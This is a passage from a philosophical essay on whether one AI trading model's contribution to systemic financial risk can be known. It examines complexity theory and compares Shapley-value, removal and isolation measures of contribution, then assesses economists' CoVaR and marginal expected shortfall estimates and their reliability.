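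The definition is too wide, because it would make the choice of a typeface for the annual report an ethical matter. An omission becomes a moral concern when it could hurt somebody. For instance, when a bank tests a trading model on past prices, its analysts may assume that the bank's own orders would not have moved those prices. This assumption is harmless for small orders, but for large ones it leaves out of the test an effect that could contribute to a crash and cost the Spanish farmer his income. Because the analysts chose the assumption, the farmer could fairly ask them to defend it.

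Woermann and Cilliers (2012), in *The ethics of complexity and the complexity of ethics*, condense this outlook into the provisional imperative, which requires people always to stay aware, when acting, of other ways of acting. They modelled it on Kant's categorical imperative, which requires people to follow only rules they could want everyone to follow. Neither imperative names a particular duty, but Kant expected his to yield principles for everybody, whereas Woermann and Cilliers say nobody can use theirs that way. The name is deliberately paradoxical. In their view, people cannot do without imperatives, yet every imperative, including this one, comes from one way of framing the world and excludes others. They expect provisionality, irony, imagination and "transgressivity" (roughly, a willingness to cross established boundaries) to sustain the attitude that the imperative calls for.

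The risk committee could follow the imperative by writing down what its tests of the model left out, listening to someone who would have drawn the limits elsewhere, and setting a date to reconsider. These habits are sensible, but they do not settle whether to withdraw the model. A committee that kept a dangerous model running would still comply if it remained aware of the alternatives. Woermann and Cilliers accept that their position provides no substantive ethics. An argument that the complexity of markets limits the duty to know therefore needs a moral principle from another source.

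### Accidents without a broken part

Dekker and colleagues apply the theory to accident investigation. In their view, investigators and courts have inherited a picture of the world from Newton's physics, and with it five assumptions:

- A system fails because one or more of its parts failed.
- Every effect has a cause that investigators can find, and a large effect has a large cause.
- People who know the starting conditions and the laws of the system can foresee harm.
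- Investigators can reconstruct what happened by working back from the outcome.
- With enough facts and good methods, they can arrive at one true account.

To show how strong the habit is, Dekker and colleagues cite R. J. Holden's 2009 analysis of American aviation accidents investigated between 1999 and 2006. Investigators attributed 96 per cent of these accidents in large part to the flight crew, and in 81 per cent they reported people as the only cause. "Crew failure" or a similar term appeared in 74 per cent of the statements of probable cause, and a third of the cases involved a violation of written guidance. Dekker and colleagues do not say how many accidents these percentages are based on. Because the figures come from what investigators wrote, they cannot show whether the investigators overlooked the wider system or the crews really did make most of the mistakes.

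After a TWA jumbo jet crashed off New York in 1996, investigators looked for what they called the "eureka part", the broken component that would explain everything, and never found it. Scott Snook studied how American fighter pilots came to shoot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq. Each time he went into the data expecting to find somebody at fault, he came out sympathetic. He found that no single person's conduct looked abnormal enough to explain the shootdown. But the helicopters still came down because pilots mistook them for hostile aircraft and fired, so his study does not support Dekker and colleagues' conclusion that bad effects can happen with no causes.

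The TWA case also supports a more modest conclusion than theirs, that an incomplete investigation can still reveal what matters most for preventing the next accident. The official investigators established that vapour in the centre fuel tank had exploded, though they could not determine for certain what had ignited it. Their finding was enough to show designers which hazard to reduce.

Dekker and colleagues derive four recommendations for investigators from Cilliers's work. They should gather as much information as possible, knowing that they cannot gather all of it. They should give up the idea of a single true story and value the differences between people's accounts. They should consider as many consequences of their findings as they can, and keep every conclusion open to revision. Only the advice to give up a single true story goes beyond the premise that knowledge is incomplete. Two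 accounts of the Taipei accident may both be incomplete, but if they disagree about whether the taxiway light had burnt out, at least one is wrong.

Dekker and colleagues reject the assumption about foreseeing harm, but they concede that decision makers in complex systems can assess the probabilities of outcomes, though not the certainties. This concession matters for systemic risk because the committee asked about a probability. If people in complex systems can assess probabilities, complexity alone does not make the committee's question unanswerable.

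### Relativism, self-contradiction and vagueness

Cilliers argues that knowledge of a complex system is limited, because it depends on what somebody chose to include, but that this does not make it arbitrary or every account equally good. A street map and an underground map of the same city leave out different things, but both are better than a map that puts the river in the wrong place. He regards relativists as disappointed believers in absolute foundations who give up on knowledge when they cannot find them. Grebe (2011), in *Complexity and the human sciences*, remarks that Cilliers seemed comfortable balancing between reductionism and relativism.

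A later critique, *On Paul Cilliers’ approach to complexity*, contends that two of his positions conflict. Cilliers held that every model is provisional and tied to a context. But he also argued that neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units, represent complex systems better than models built from explicit rules. If the first position is right, he seems to have no basis for calling one type of model better than another. He could reply that neural networks are merely the best by present standards. According to the critique, he would then have to accept that physics, too, is better than astrology only by present standards.

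Part of this objection fails, because people can rank two imperfect models by how well they predict new cases and still expect somebody to build a better one. The ranking is provisional but not arbitrary, and astrology ranks low. The objection has more force against some stronger statements in this literature. For example, Woermann and colleagues deny that models correspond to an objective reality, and Dekker and colleagues deny that there is an objective reality that accurate methods could reach. If there is nothing independent for a prediction to be right or wrong about, the ranking loses its basis. The first premise does not depend on these statements, since it requires only that a market has more features than any model of it includes.

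Some critics see a contradiction in claiming to know that one cannot know. Jürgen Habermas made a similar objection to Jacques Derrida, the French philosopher on whom Cilliers drew, arguing that anyone who argues against reason has to use reason to do it. Cilliers admits that his own claim, that nobody can ever have complete knowledge of complex systems, looks like the kind of absolute statement it rules out. He responds by criticising the test for such contradictions. "When I am rational I will always be right" passes it easily, while the modest remark that perhaps some sentences are not perfectly clear does not pass so easily. He thinks a test that favours boasting over caution is of little use for complex matters, but he accepts that some tension between what one says and how one says it is unavoidable.

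Cilliers could have conceded less to the objection that his claim contradicts itself. A man can consistently say that he knows his address book is incomplete, because knowing that something is missing does not require knowing everything. The claim that all models of a market leave something out is consistent for the same reason. The objection does apply to a bolder sentence in the same paper, where Cilliers writes that people cannot make purely objective and final claims about the complex world. He seems to offer this as a final claim about the complex world, so it applies to itself.

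The remaining objection is that people who are so careful about their claims end up saying nothing definite. Cilliers agrees that this is often true, and complains about academics who use words such as "chaos" and "complexity" only to sound acceptable. But he insists that modest claims need not be vague and that people can make "clear, testable assertions about complex systems". The theory itself supplies few of them. He says in the 2000 paper that it offers general guidelines and cannot help anyone make accurate predictions. The evidence for a definite claim about one trading model has to come from finance.

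### An objection from safety engineering

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who has worked on safety for forty years, doubts that complexity theory is the right theory for systems that people have built. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) compares it with system theory, the older body of ideas behind her own methods. Both theories deal with feedback and nonlinear interactions, and according to both, one cannot understand a system by studying its parts separately. In system theory, however, any system can show emergent behaviour, and no special class of complex systems is beyond understanding.

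She considers complexity theory suitable for natural systems whose design nobody knows, such as the weather, and for some undesigned social systems, such as communities. An aircraft does not spontaneously reorganise itself. Its designers know how it works and can usually predict its emergent behaviour. She believes that many social systems, perhaps most, are also designed, including aviation regulation and a company's management structure.

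*Safety III* is largely an attack on another safety researcher, Erik Hollnagel, who had named financial markets as a possible example of "intractable" systems, which change faster than anyone can describe them. Leveson replies that markets are partly designed, with rules against dangerous conduct and procedures for halting trade when panic seems to be setting in. American exchanges, for example, normally stop trading for fifteen minutes when the main share index has fallen 7 per cent in a day. The people who wrote that rule did not need to know why traders would sell. Engineers often achieve safety by preventing certain states of a system rather than by predicting everything it will do.

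This shows that people are not helpless without complete knowledge, but it does not refute the first premise. Leveson herself says that no engineer she has met believes everything can be foreseen. Although people designed the halts, nobody designed the mix of trading programs running on a given afternoon or how those programs will respond to one another. Traders may even sell sooner if they expect a halt.

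One of her recommendations for the future of the field lends some support to Svetlova's doubts. She advises engineers to rely less on probabilistic methods, because these are not accurate for complex systems. She does not need probabilities, since her method is to find hazards and design controls for them, but the risk committee asked for one. She is thus sceptical about putting probabilities on the failures of designed systems, even though she criticises complexity theory and is confident that people can make such systems safe. Inaccurate estimates may still be good enough for some decisions, and she does not say that nobody could ever improve them.

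### From incomplete knowledge to one unknowable fact

Despite these objections, the first premise holds in a modest form: every usable model of a complex system leaves something out, and nobody can be certain beforehand that the omission is harmless. The second premise is that nobody can know one participant's contribution to systemic risk. The two premises have different logical forms, so the second is not an instance of the first.

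Incompleteness: for every model, there is some question that it cannot answer.

Unknowability: there is some question that no model can answer.

Every account of a complex system can leave something out without any one fact being missing from all of them. In the market of twenty programs, an alphabetical list of the programs that sold leaves out the times of the sales, and a list of the times leaves out the sellers, so each record contains what the other omits. In his 2002 paper, Cilliers similarly expects something always to elude people's understanding of a complex system, but he thinks that the limits can shift and will differ from one perspective to another. He also denies that his argument concerns anything "metaphysically unknowable".

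Even if there were questions that no model could answer, someone would still have to show that the committee's question was one of them. Incomplete models answer many specific questions about complex systems well. A life insurer has 100,000 customers of similar age and health, each with a 1 per cent chance of dying within the year. The insurer knows almost nothing about their cells, their quarrels or their driving. If the deaths are independent of one another, it can still expect about 1,000 deaths, and between 940 and 1,060 in roughly nineteen years out of twenty. It can set its premiums without knowing which customers will die.

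Medical researchers can also say how much one factor adds to a risk. By comparing many smokers with many non-smokers, they found that smoking greatly increases the chance of lung cancer. They did not need to follow the disease cell by cell or predict which smokers would fall ill. The human body has the features Cilliers lists, since it is open, has a history and is full of nonlinear interactions. Complexity alone therefore does not make contributions to risk unknowable.

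The insurer's forecast would fail in an epidemic because its model leaves out causes that kill many customers together. Similarly, a bank that assesses its trading model in isolation leaves out the other firms that will sell on the same signal. Cilliers's argument gives good reason to suspect that models of systemic risk will often fail in this way, because such risk consists largely of interactions. The insurer can check its assumption against decades of records, and the medical researchers had thousands of people to compare, but a financial regulator has few crashes to learn from, and the market may have changed a good deal between them. These difficulties are specific to the question and the evidence, and they support the second premise better than any general statement about complexity does.

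Cilliers comes close to a general reason once. Systemic risk is an emergent property, and in the 2002 paper he asks in passing whether people can know about emergent properties, and suggests that perhaps they cannot. He gives no argument for this, and it is hard to believe as a general claim. A traffic jam is emergent, but drivers can easily recognise one, and traffic engineers can often say which junction makes the jams worse.

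To establish the second premise, one would have to show that two markets could match in everything anyone could ever observe and still differ in how much the firm's model adds to the risk of collapse. These observations would include all the other firms' records and the results of any experiment or simulation people could run. The difference would also have to matter for a decision, for example by putting the two markets on opposite sides of the level of added risk at which the firm ought to withdraw the model. Comparing the markets would first require defining what it means for one model to "add" a certain amount to a risk that arises from many models acting together.

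## What an individual system's contribution means

One AI system's "contribution" to systemic risk can mean several things, and someone who knew every relevant fact could still get widely different amounts depending on which meaning they used. The second premise, however, assumes a single amount that somebody might or might not know.

### Three measures of one program's contribution

Suppose three trading programs, A, B and C, run in the same market. B and C each trade in a way that makes prices dip for a moment, which does no harm by itself. A sells heavily whenever prices dip. Write v(S) for the loss to the public, in millions of dollars, on a day when only the programs in the group S are running:

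- v(A) = v(B) = v(C) = 0
- v(A, B) = 60 and v(A, C) = 60
- v(B, C) = 0
- v(A, B, C) = 90

There is no loss when none of them runs.

The simplest measure is the loss that program i causes when it runs alone:

aᵢ = v(i).

This is 0 for all three programs. A firm that tests its program in isolation learns this number and may conclude that the program is safe.

Another measure is the loss that would disappear if one program stopped while the others kept running. If N is the group of all the programs,

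rᵢ = v(N) − v(N without i).

For A this is 90 − 0 = 90, and for B and C it is 90 − 60 = 30 each. The three numbers sum to 150, although the public lost only 90. Without A there would be no loss, so A's 90 includes the 30 that would disappear without B and the 30 that would disappear without C.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a measure in 1953 that avoids this double counting. Imagine that the programs join the market one after another, and note how much each adds to the loss when it joins. A program's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over all possible orders:

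| Order of joining | Added by A | Added by B | Added by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| B, A, C | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **50** | **20** | **20** |

For n programs the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every group S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of programs in S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the programs in S come before i.

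Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2010), in *Attributing systemic risk to individual institutions*, applied this method to banks. The advantages they list are that the shares add up exactly to the total, do not depend on how the banks are labelled, and are zero for a bank that carries no risk. Someone unsure which model of risk is right can also average several models, and the shares average in the same way. Shapley proved that no other rule has all of these properties.

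The same shares can be calculated another way. A and B together produce a loss of 60 that neither produces alone, and so do A and C. These amounts add up to 120, which is 30 more than the loss when all three run, so the combination of all three has an effect of −30, perhaps because A runs out of stock to sell. The Shapley value splits each of these amounts equally among the programs involved, so A gets 30 + 30 − 10 = 50, while B and C get 30 − 10 = 20 each. The equal split is a choice built into the rule, and nothing about the market makes it the correct one. Svetlova wants ethicists to analyze relationships between programs rather than single programs. Someone who followed her could report the two losses of 60 and the −30 without splitting them.

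The choice of measure also matters in models of banking. Tarashev and colleagues imagine four banks of equal size whose expected loss in extreme events is 18.4 cents per dollar of exposure. Removing the bank most exposed to a shared source of risk lowers this to 15.3 cents, and removing the least exposed bank lowers it to 17.6. The most exposed bank contributes nearly four times as much as the least exposed one when contribution is measured by removal. Their Shapley shares are much closer, at 27 and 20 per cent.

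All three measures agree when losses simply add up. If each program caused a loss of 30 whatever the others did, its contribution would be 30 by all three measures. The measures differ when programs interact. *MACIE* (2025), a method for explaining the behaviour of groups of AI agents, estimates each agent's effect separately but offers Shapley values as an option, because separate estimates may be unfair to agents that interact strongly.

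### When there are more causes than the loss needed

In a variant of this market, any two of the programs cause a loss of 90 million dollars, all three together cause the same loss, and one alone causes none. If all three are running, switching off any one makes no difference, because the other two still cause the whole loss. Each program's contribution is therefore zero, whether it is measured by removing the program or by running it alone, although together they cost the public 90 million dollars. The Shapley value is 30 million dollars for each, since the second program to join always adds the whole loss, and each program comes second in a third of the orders.

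Philosophers and lawyers call such an outcome overdetermined, meaning that it had more causes than it needed. If three judges vote to convict and two votes would have been enough, the verdict would have been the same without any one of their votes. It would be odd to conclude that the judges had nothing to do with the verdict, or that the three programs had nothing to do with the loss. Whether being dispensable removes blame is a separate question.

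*Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) addresses the same problem for agents that move through a shared space. A causal responsibility gap arises when a group is causally responsible for an outcome but no individual member is. The paper proposes testing individuals and then groups to find the smallest groups that produce the effect. In the market where any two of the three programs are enough, these groups are the three possible pairs.

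Under the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test used by lawyers, a program is a cause if it belongs to some group that was enough to produce the loss but would not have been enough without it. This test does not depend on removing one program from the full group. A passes because A and B were enough and B alone was not, and B and C pass for the same reason. Because the test gives only a yes or a no, *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) adapts it to AI agents and then uses the Shapley value to measure how much responsibility each one bears. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez) uses the Shapley value in a similar way to assess what each wrongdoer contributed to an overdetermined harm.

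The Shapley value divides the loss among a given list of participants, so the result depends on who is counted as a participant. Svetlova mentions both an individual AI and a single company, and the two can give different results. Suppose one company owns B and C in the market where any two programs are enough to cause the loss. If the programs are counted separately, B and C have shares of 30 each. If the company is counted as one participant, its share is 90 and A's is 0, because the company can cause the whole loss by itself and A adds nothing whether it joins first or last. The company could therefore lower its share from 90 to a combined 60 by splitting into two firms, even if the programs made the same trades.

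### Whether interacting causes have separate amounts

A sceptic can say that these difficulties come from looking for something that does not exist. Lewontin (1974) made this argument about genes and environments in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. If one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. Lewontin thought it just as absurd to say that genes account for a certain number of centimetres of a person's height and the environment for the rest. When causes interact, he wrote, it is "conceptually impossible to assign quantitative values to the causes of that individual event".

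Geneticists tried to avoid dividing one man's height between genes and environment by asking how much of the variation in height across a population is associated with genetic differences. Lewontin objects that this is a different question, and that its answer depends on which population is studied. The same problem arises with two trading programs, A and B, that cause a loss of 60 on days when both run and no loss otherwise. If B runs every day and A runs on half the days, A accounts for all the variation in losses, but B accounts for all of it if the schedules are swapped, even though the programs interact in the same way in both cases.

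Removing one source of variation can increase the total variation. If each program runs on half the days, independently of the other, they coincide on a quarter of the days, and the variance of the daily loss is 60² × ¼ × ¾ = 675. If B then starts to run every day, it no longer varies, but the programs coincide on half the days, and the variance of the loss rises to 60² × ½ × ½ = 900.

Lewontin wanted researchers to study the norm of reaction, a table of the traits that result from every combination of genes and environment. The list of losses for every combination of programs is the same kind of table. Somebody who has the whole list can say what will happen if any program stops, and would learn nothing more about the market by calculating how much of the loss is "due to" A.

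In *Apportioning causal responsibility* (1988), the philosopher Elliott Sober compared such cases with physics. Physicists can say whether gravity or electricity does more to accelerate a particle, because they can calculate each force as if the other were absent, using Newton's law for gravity and Coulomb's law for electricity, and then add the two. An organism's height cannot be divided between genes and environment in this way, because genes would produce no height without an environment. Trading losses that arise only from combinations of programs cannot be divided this way either. A sells nothing unless B or C makes prices dip, so A causes no separate loss that could be added to a loss from B.

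According to Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, it is widely accepted that giving particular credit to one of two interacting factors makes no sense in a single case. Some philosophers still want to divide responsibility by causal contribution. *Brute Luck and Responsibility* (2010), for example, bases partial responsibility for an outcome on partial causal contribution to it. Any such account needs a rule for causes that interact.

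The Shapley value is such a rule, but it does not refute Lewontin. It assigns half the credit for the wall to the man who mixes the mortar and half to the man who lays the bricks, because neither can build anything without the other. This may be a fair way to divide their pay, but examining the wall would not show that half of it came from mixing mortar.

### A crash that happened and a crash that may happen

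Lewontin's argument concerns an event that has already occurred, whereas the risk committee wants to know how much its model adds to the probability of a future collapse. In Sober and Papineau's *Causal Factors, Causal Inference, Causal Explanation*, Sober distinguishes two concepts of cause. On the probabilistic theory he discusses, smoking is a positive causal factor in heart attacks if it raises everyone's chance of having one, or at least raises somebody's chance and lowers nobody's. One can know this about smoking without knowing whether it caused a particular smoker's heart attack.

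The two kinds of contribution can differ sharply for the same program. Take the market where any two programs are enough for a loss of 90, and suppose that each program sells on a given day with a probability of 10 per cent, independently of the others. The probability that at least two sell is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

or 2.8 per cent. Without A, the loss would occur only if both B and C sold, which has a probability of 1 per cent. A therefore adds 1.8 percentage points to the daily risk. Yet on a day when all three sell, the loss would have been the same without A. An investigator who reports this afterwards does not contradict an analyst who said the day before that A was adding 1.8 points. The analyst's figure comes from the days on which A and exactly one other program sell, and on those days A does make the difference.

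The measures still disagree when applied to probabilities instead of events. Removing B or C also lowers the risk by 1.8 points, so the three systems' contributions add up to 5.4 points, nearly twice the whole risk of 2.8 points. The Shapley value divides the 2.8 points equally, giving each system about 0.93.

Mu and Najib give an example in which the participants differ. Two self-driving vehicles approach a junction in the snow and will certainly collide if neither brakes. A vehicle that brakes may still fail to stop, with probability 0.2 for the first and 0.6 for the second, so if both brake they collide with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. If neither brakes, Mu and Najib divide only 1 − 0.12 = 0.88 between the vehicles, because braking could not have lowered the probability of a crash below 0.12. The first vehicle gets 0.64 and the second 0.24, because the first could have done more to prevent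 the crash by braking. By removal, the figures would be 0.8 and 0.4.

These shares depend on what one assumes the vehicles should have done. Mu and Najib compare each vehicle's conduct with the conduct that would have made a crash least likely. If the comparison is instead with vehicles that brake half the time, the shares fall to 0.36 and 0.16. Mu and Najib do not aim to formalise moral responsibility or claim to give a definitive account of responsibility. A trading program's contribution may likewise look large compared with having no trader at all, but small compared with a human trader who would have panicked at the same moment.

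### Hidden facts and questions with several answers

In the market where A reacts to dips, A's contribution is 0 when it runs alone, 90 by removal and 50 by the Shapley value. All three answers are correct because each measures contribution in a different way. A's contribution is still knowable, just as the distance from London to Paris is knowable even though it differs by road and by air.

A's contribution can also be unknown because a fact is missing. Suppose B and C have never run without A, and no one can tell whether they would cause a loss of 0 or of 60 by themselves. A's contribution by removal is then either 90 or 30, and choosing a definition will not settle which. This is non-knowledge, because a complete list of losses for every combination of programs would settle it, though that list would not determine which of the three measures to use.

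The argument about the limits of duties to know requires a fact about the system's contribution that is hidden. If the only difficulty is that different measures give different answers, nobody can know "the" contribution because there isn't a single one. But this does not excuse a firm from investigating, and it should be able to say which measure it used and why. Svetlova reports that researchers on the ethics of systemic risk regard an individual's contribution as "unclear and marginal". It may be unclear because nobody knows what would happen without the program, or because nobody has said which measure they mean. Only the first reason could support the argument's second premise.

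The right measure depends partly on its purpose. Tarashev and colleagues show how much the choice can matter with ten imaginary banks, five small and five large, that are all equally likely to fail. They divide the same total risk among the banks in two ways. When they count how much each bank raises the risk of every possible group of banks, the small banks receive 34 per cent of the total. When they count only the losses each bank would suffer in the extreme event that defines the total, the small banks receive nothing, because in this example the event is the failure of two large banks. Tarashev and colleagues recommend the first method for rules meant to limit each bank's effect on the system, and the second for pricing insurance against the event.

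The choice is also partly moral. The ordinary Shapley value gives equal weight to every order in which the programs could join. Garratt, Webber and Willison, in *Using Shapley’s asymmetric power index to measure banks’ contributions to systemic risk*, use a generalised version that can give some orders more weight than others. In the market where A reacts to dips, A's share is 0 if we count only the orders in which A joins first, and 90 if we count only those in which it joins last. Two people who agree on every fact about the market could still disagree about A's share. One might weight the orders to reflect who arrived earlier, because newcomers should answer for whatever they add to an existing market, while the other might reject that weighting because being there first earns no privilege.

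Courts face similar choices when several people have caused one injury. In *Causal Comparisons*, the legal scholar Robert Strassfeld examines several meanings of the claim that one cause was more important than another, and considers whether courts could use such comparisons to apportion legal responsibility. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, describes apportionment in two steps, first by causation and then by responsibility. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, show that these steps correspond to a weighted Shapley value, which can give some participants a larger part of a shared loss than others.

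Dehez and Ferey (2013), in *How to share joint liability*, call a division of damages acceptable if no group of wrongdoers could object to it. They prove, for the cases they model, that every weighted Shapley value gives an acceptable division and that every acceptable division corresponds to some set of weights. A judge who chooses an acceptable division therefore implicitly weights the wrongdoers, which makes the moral element in dividing damages harder to avoid.

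### Asking a question that has an answer

People can often remove the ambiguity by saying exactly what they want to know. Bluhm and Krahnen (2014), in *Systemic Risk in an Interconnected Banking System with Endogenous Asset Markets*, report that once they have fixed a measure of risk for the whole system, each bank's contribution is "well defined". The risk committee, for example, has to decide whether to keep its model running, so it needs the measure by removal, which is what would change if the model stopped. It does not need to divide a crash among several firms.

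The committee could state its question fully by asking how many percentage points lower the probability of a 20 per cent fall in share prices within the next year would be if the firm replaced the model with human traders tomorrow. It should also specify whether other firms would carry on as before or react. For instance, if the firm's clients would move their money to a rival that runs the same model, switching it off might not reduce the risk at all. Each version of the question is precise, though the answers can differ.

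Lewontin's argument does not count against questions of this kind, because we can compare two totals without dividing either of them. Even Lewontin accepts that we can ask how a plant would grow in different soil. A philosopher who believes that human choices are undetermined might doubt that there is a fact about what traders would have done without the model. But the committee asked for a probability, so its question would have an answer if each of the traders' possible responses had a probability.

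The second premise can then be restated as the claim that nobody can know how the probability of a collapse would change if one particular model stopped running under stated conditions. That fact could be hidden, because the committee is asking about the difference between the market with the model and the market without it, and on any given day people can observe only one of them.

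## How far a contribution can be measured

Nobody can observe the market with and without the firm's trading model on the same day, so the risk committee has to estimate how much the model changes the probability of a collapse. Economists have the most experience with this problem. Since the 2008 financial crisis, they have tried to measure how much individual banks contribute to systemic risk, and have tested how reliable their estimates are.

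### Measures that use share prices

Banks commonly describe their own risk by value at risk, or VaR. A bank's weekly 99 per cent VaR is the loss that it stays within in 99 weeks out of 100. If Xᵢ is bank i's percentage loss in a week, and q is the chosen percentage,

Pr(Xᵢ ≤ VaRᵢ(q)) = q.

VaR describes a bank in isolation, so it misses any danger that the bank poses to others. Adrian and Brunnermeier, in *CoVaR*, therefore compare the VaR of the whole financial sector in two situations, one in which bank i is in distress and one in which it is having a typical week. They call the difference ΔCoVaR, where "Co" stands for "conditional":

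ΔCoVaRᵢ = (sector's VaR when Xᵢ = VaRᵢ(99%)) − (sector's VaR when Xᵢ = VaRᵢ(50%)).

Suppose the sector's 99 per cent VaR is 2 per cent when the bank has a typical week and 5 per cent when the bank is in distress. The bank's ΔCoVaR is then three percentage points.

A bank's loss hardly ever equals its 99 per cent VaR exactly, so Adrian and Brunnermeier use all the weeks in their data to fit a line, α + βXᵢ, that gives the sector's VaR for any loss at the bank. ΔCoVaR is β times the difference between the bank's VaR at 99 and at 50 per cent. They calculated it for 1,823 American financial institutions, using data from 1971 to 2013. A forecasting version that used only data up to the end of 2006 would have predicted more than a third of the ΔCoVaR they later measured for the crisis of 2007–09.

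Acharya, Pedersen and colleagues (2010), in *Measuring Systemic Risk*, reverse the condition and look at how much a bank loses when the whole sector is doing badly. Let the sector's return R be the sum of the banks' returns rᵢ, each multiplied by the bank's weight yᵢ. The sector's expected shortfall is its average loss on its worst days:

ES = −E[R | R ≤ −VaR] = −Σ yᵢ · E[rᵢ | R ≤ −VaR].

A bank's marginal expected shortfall, or MES, is the rate at which this total grows as the bank's weight increases:

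MESᵢ = ∂ES/∂yᵢ = −E[rᵢ | R ≤ −VaR].

MES is easy to estimate as a bank's average return on the market's worst 5 per cent of days. If two equally large banks make up the sector and lose 4 and 8 per cent on such days, the sector's expected shortfall is 6 per cent. The first bank contributes two percentage points of this and the second contributes four, so the shares add up to the total. Acharya and colleagues report that MES, together with how much a firm had borrowed, helped to predict which firms would lose most in the crisis.

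The committee can't answer its question with either number, because both measure how losses move together and not what causes them. MES can be high for a firm that is harmed by a crisis but did not help cause it. Adrian and Brunnermeier give the example of a venture capital firm whose returns are mostly noise. It suffers in a financial crisis along with everyone else, but its own bad weeks have little to do with the rest of the sector.

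ΔCoVaR is correctly low for the venture capital firm, but it can be high for a firm whose removal would change little. A small fund that holds the same shares as a hundred larger ones has its worst weeks when the sector does, so its ΔCoVaR is high, although the sector would be about as fragile without it. Adrian and Brunnermeier intend this, because a herd of small firms can be dangerous even if no single member is. If a large bank with a ΔCoVaR of three points splits into ten identical small ones, each also has a ΔCoVaR of three points. Adrian and Brunnermeier state that the measure does not causally allocate systemic risk to institutions.

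Both measures also need a history of gains and losses. A trading model has no share price, but the firm knows what the model earned each day. The firm could use this record to calculate the model's ΔCoVaR, as Adrian and Brunnermeier suggest doing for each strategy of a fund that pursues several. If the model is new, or changes as it learns, the firm will have little relevant history.

### How large the errors are

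Even established banks with decades of share prices are hard to rank. In *Can We Prove a Bank Guilty of Creating Systemic Risk?*, Danielsson, James and colleagues (2015) tested both measures under favourable conditions. They assumed that each measure captures exactly what a regulator wants to know, leaving limited data as the only source of error.

They took the daily returns of the 200 largest American financial firms from 1974 to 2012, in five-year windows, and classed the 20 firms with the highest true scores in each window as systemically risky. To see how much the ranking depended on chance, they drew blocks of about 40 days at random from the data, joined them into an artificial history, and ranked the firms again. They repeated this 1,000 times. They treated a firm as "guilty" beyond a reasonable doubt if it was in the top 20 in at least 900 of the 1,000 rankings. The reliability of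 a measure is the number of guilty firms divided by the number of risky ones.

MES had an average reliability of 38.6 per cent, with a standard deviation of 15.8 points from year to year, so it identified about eight of the 20 risky firms. ΔCoVaR had a reliability of 6.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 6.2 points, and identified one or two. Danielsson and colleagues calculated that a regulator would need a reliability of 75 per cent to target only the risky banks. Their results changed when they counted more or fewer firms as risky or used less data, but both measures stayed well below 75 per cent.

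| Firms counted as risky | Years of data | Reliability of MES | Reliability of ΔCoVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 200 | 5 | 27% | 1% |
| 20 of 200 | 5 | 39% | 6% |
| 50 of 200 | 5 | 54% | 21% |
| 50 of 200 | 2 | 44% | 12% |

Five years contain about 1,260 trading days. MES depends on only the worst 5 per cent of them, about 63 days, and Danielsson and colleagues based ΔCoVaR on the worst 1 per cent, about 13 days. This probably explains much of the difference between the two measures. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so halving it would take four times as many days, or 20 years of data. But a bank may be a very different business after 20 years. Danielsson and colleagues conclude that useful data are necessarily limited because banks and the financial system keep changing.

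Their test is less damaging to other uses of the measures. It requires 90 per cent confidence because stricter rules put a bank at a disadvantage, but a risk committee might reasonably act on weaker evidence. The firm with the highest score usually passed. The test also covers only what share prices reveal. A regulator can demand to see a bank's loans, debts and trading positions, and could try to calculate the bank's effect on others directly.

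### Small errors in a network of contracts

A regulator who tries to measure contributions has to account for banks lending to one another. Whether one bank can pay depends on whether its debtors pay, which depends on their own debtors. *The price of complexity in financial networks* (Battiston, Caldarelli and colleagues, 2016) shows with a mathematical model that small errors about the network of contracts can lead to large errors in the estimated probability of systemic default.

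In slides on the model, Battiston (2020) divides each bank's assets into claims on other banks and assets outside the network. The outside assets change in value by a random amount:

aᵢ(2) = aᵢ(1) · (1 + μ + σuᵢ),

where μ is the expected return, σ sets the size of the shock and uᵢ is a random number with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A claim on another bank pays in full if that bank survives, and only a fraction R, the recovery rate, if it defaults.

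An example with invented numbers shows how a small error can have a large effect. Each of two banks has outside assets worth 90 million dollars, is owed 20 million by the other, and has total debts of 100 million. If both pay, each has 110 million and can cover its debts. If both default, each has 90 + 20R million, where R is the recovery rate. If R is 51 per cent, each has 100.2 million, which covers its debts, so a double default cannot occur. If R is 49 per cent, each has 99.8 million, and a double default is possible. A regulator whose estimate of R is wrong by two percentage points could therefore miss the danger.

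The example works only because 90 million is close to a critical level. If the outside assets were worth 95 million, a double default would be impossible at either recovery rate, and at 85 million it would be possible at both. Battiston and colleagues show only that errors can become large. How large they are for a real banking system depends on how many banks are near such a level and how likely a shock is to push several of them past it together.

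Regulators also often lack precise data on the network. They may know from a bank's balance sheet how much it has lent to other banks in total, but not how much it has lent to each. In *Network sensitivity of systemic risk*, Ramadiah, Di Gangi and colleagues generalise a method for reconstructing the missing links from balance sheets, and find that systemic risk is extremely sensitive to features of the network. Two reconstructions that fit the same balance sheets may therefore give quite different estimates of the risk.

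Hemenway and Khanna (2015), in *Sensitivity and Computational Complexity in Financial Networks*, prove a related result for firms that own shares in one another. They use an existing model by Elliott, Golub and Jackson, in which all value comes ultimately from underlying assets. If D records who owns the assets, p their prices, and C which fraction of each firm the other firms own, the value of what the firms hold is

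V = Dp + CV, and therefore V = (I − C)⁻¹Dp.

This counts some assets many times, so a firm's market value is only the part of V that belongs to investors outside the network.

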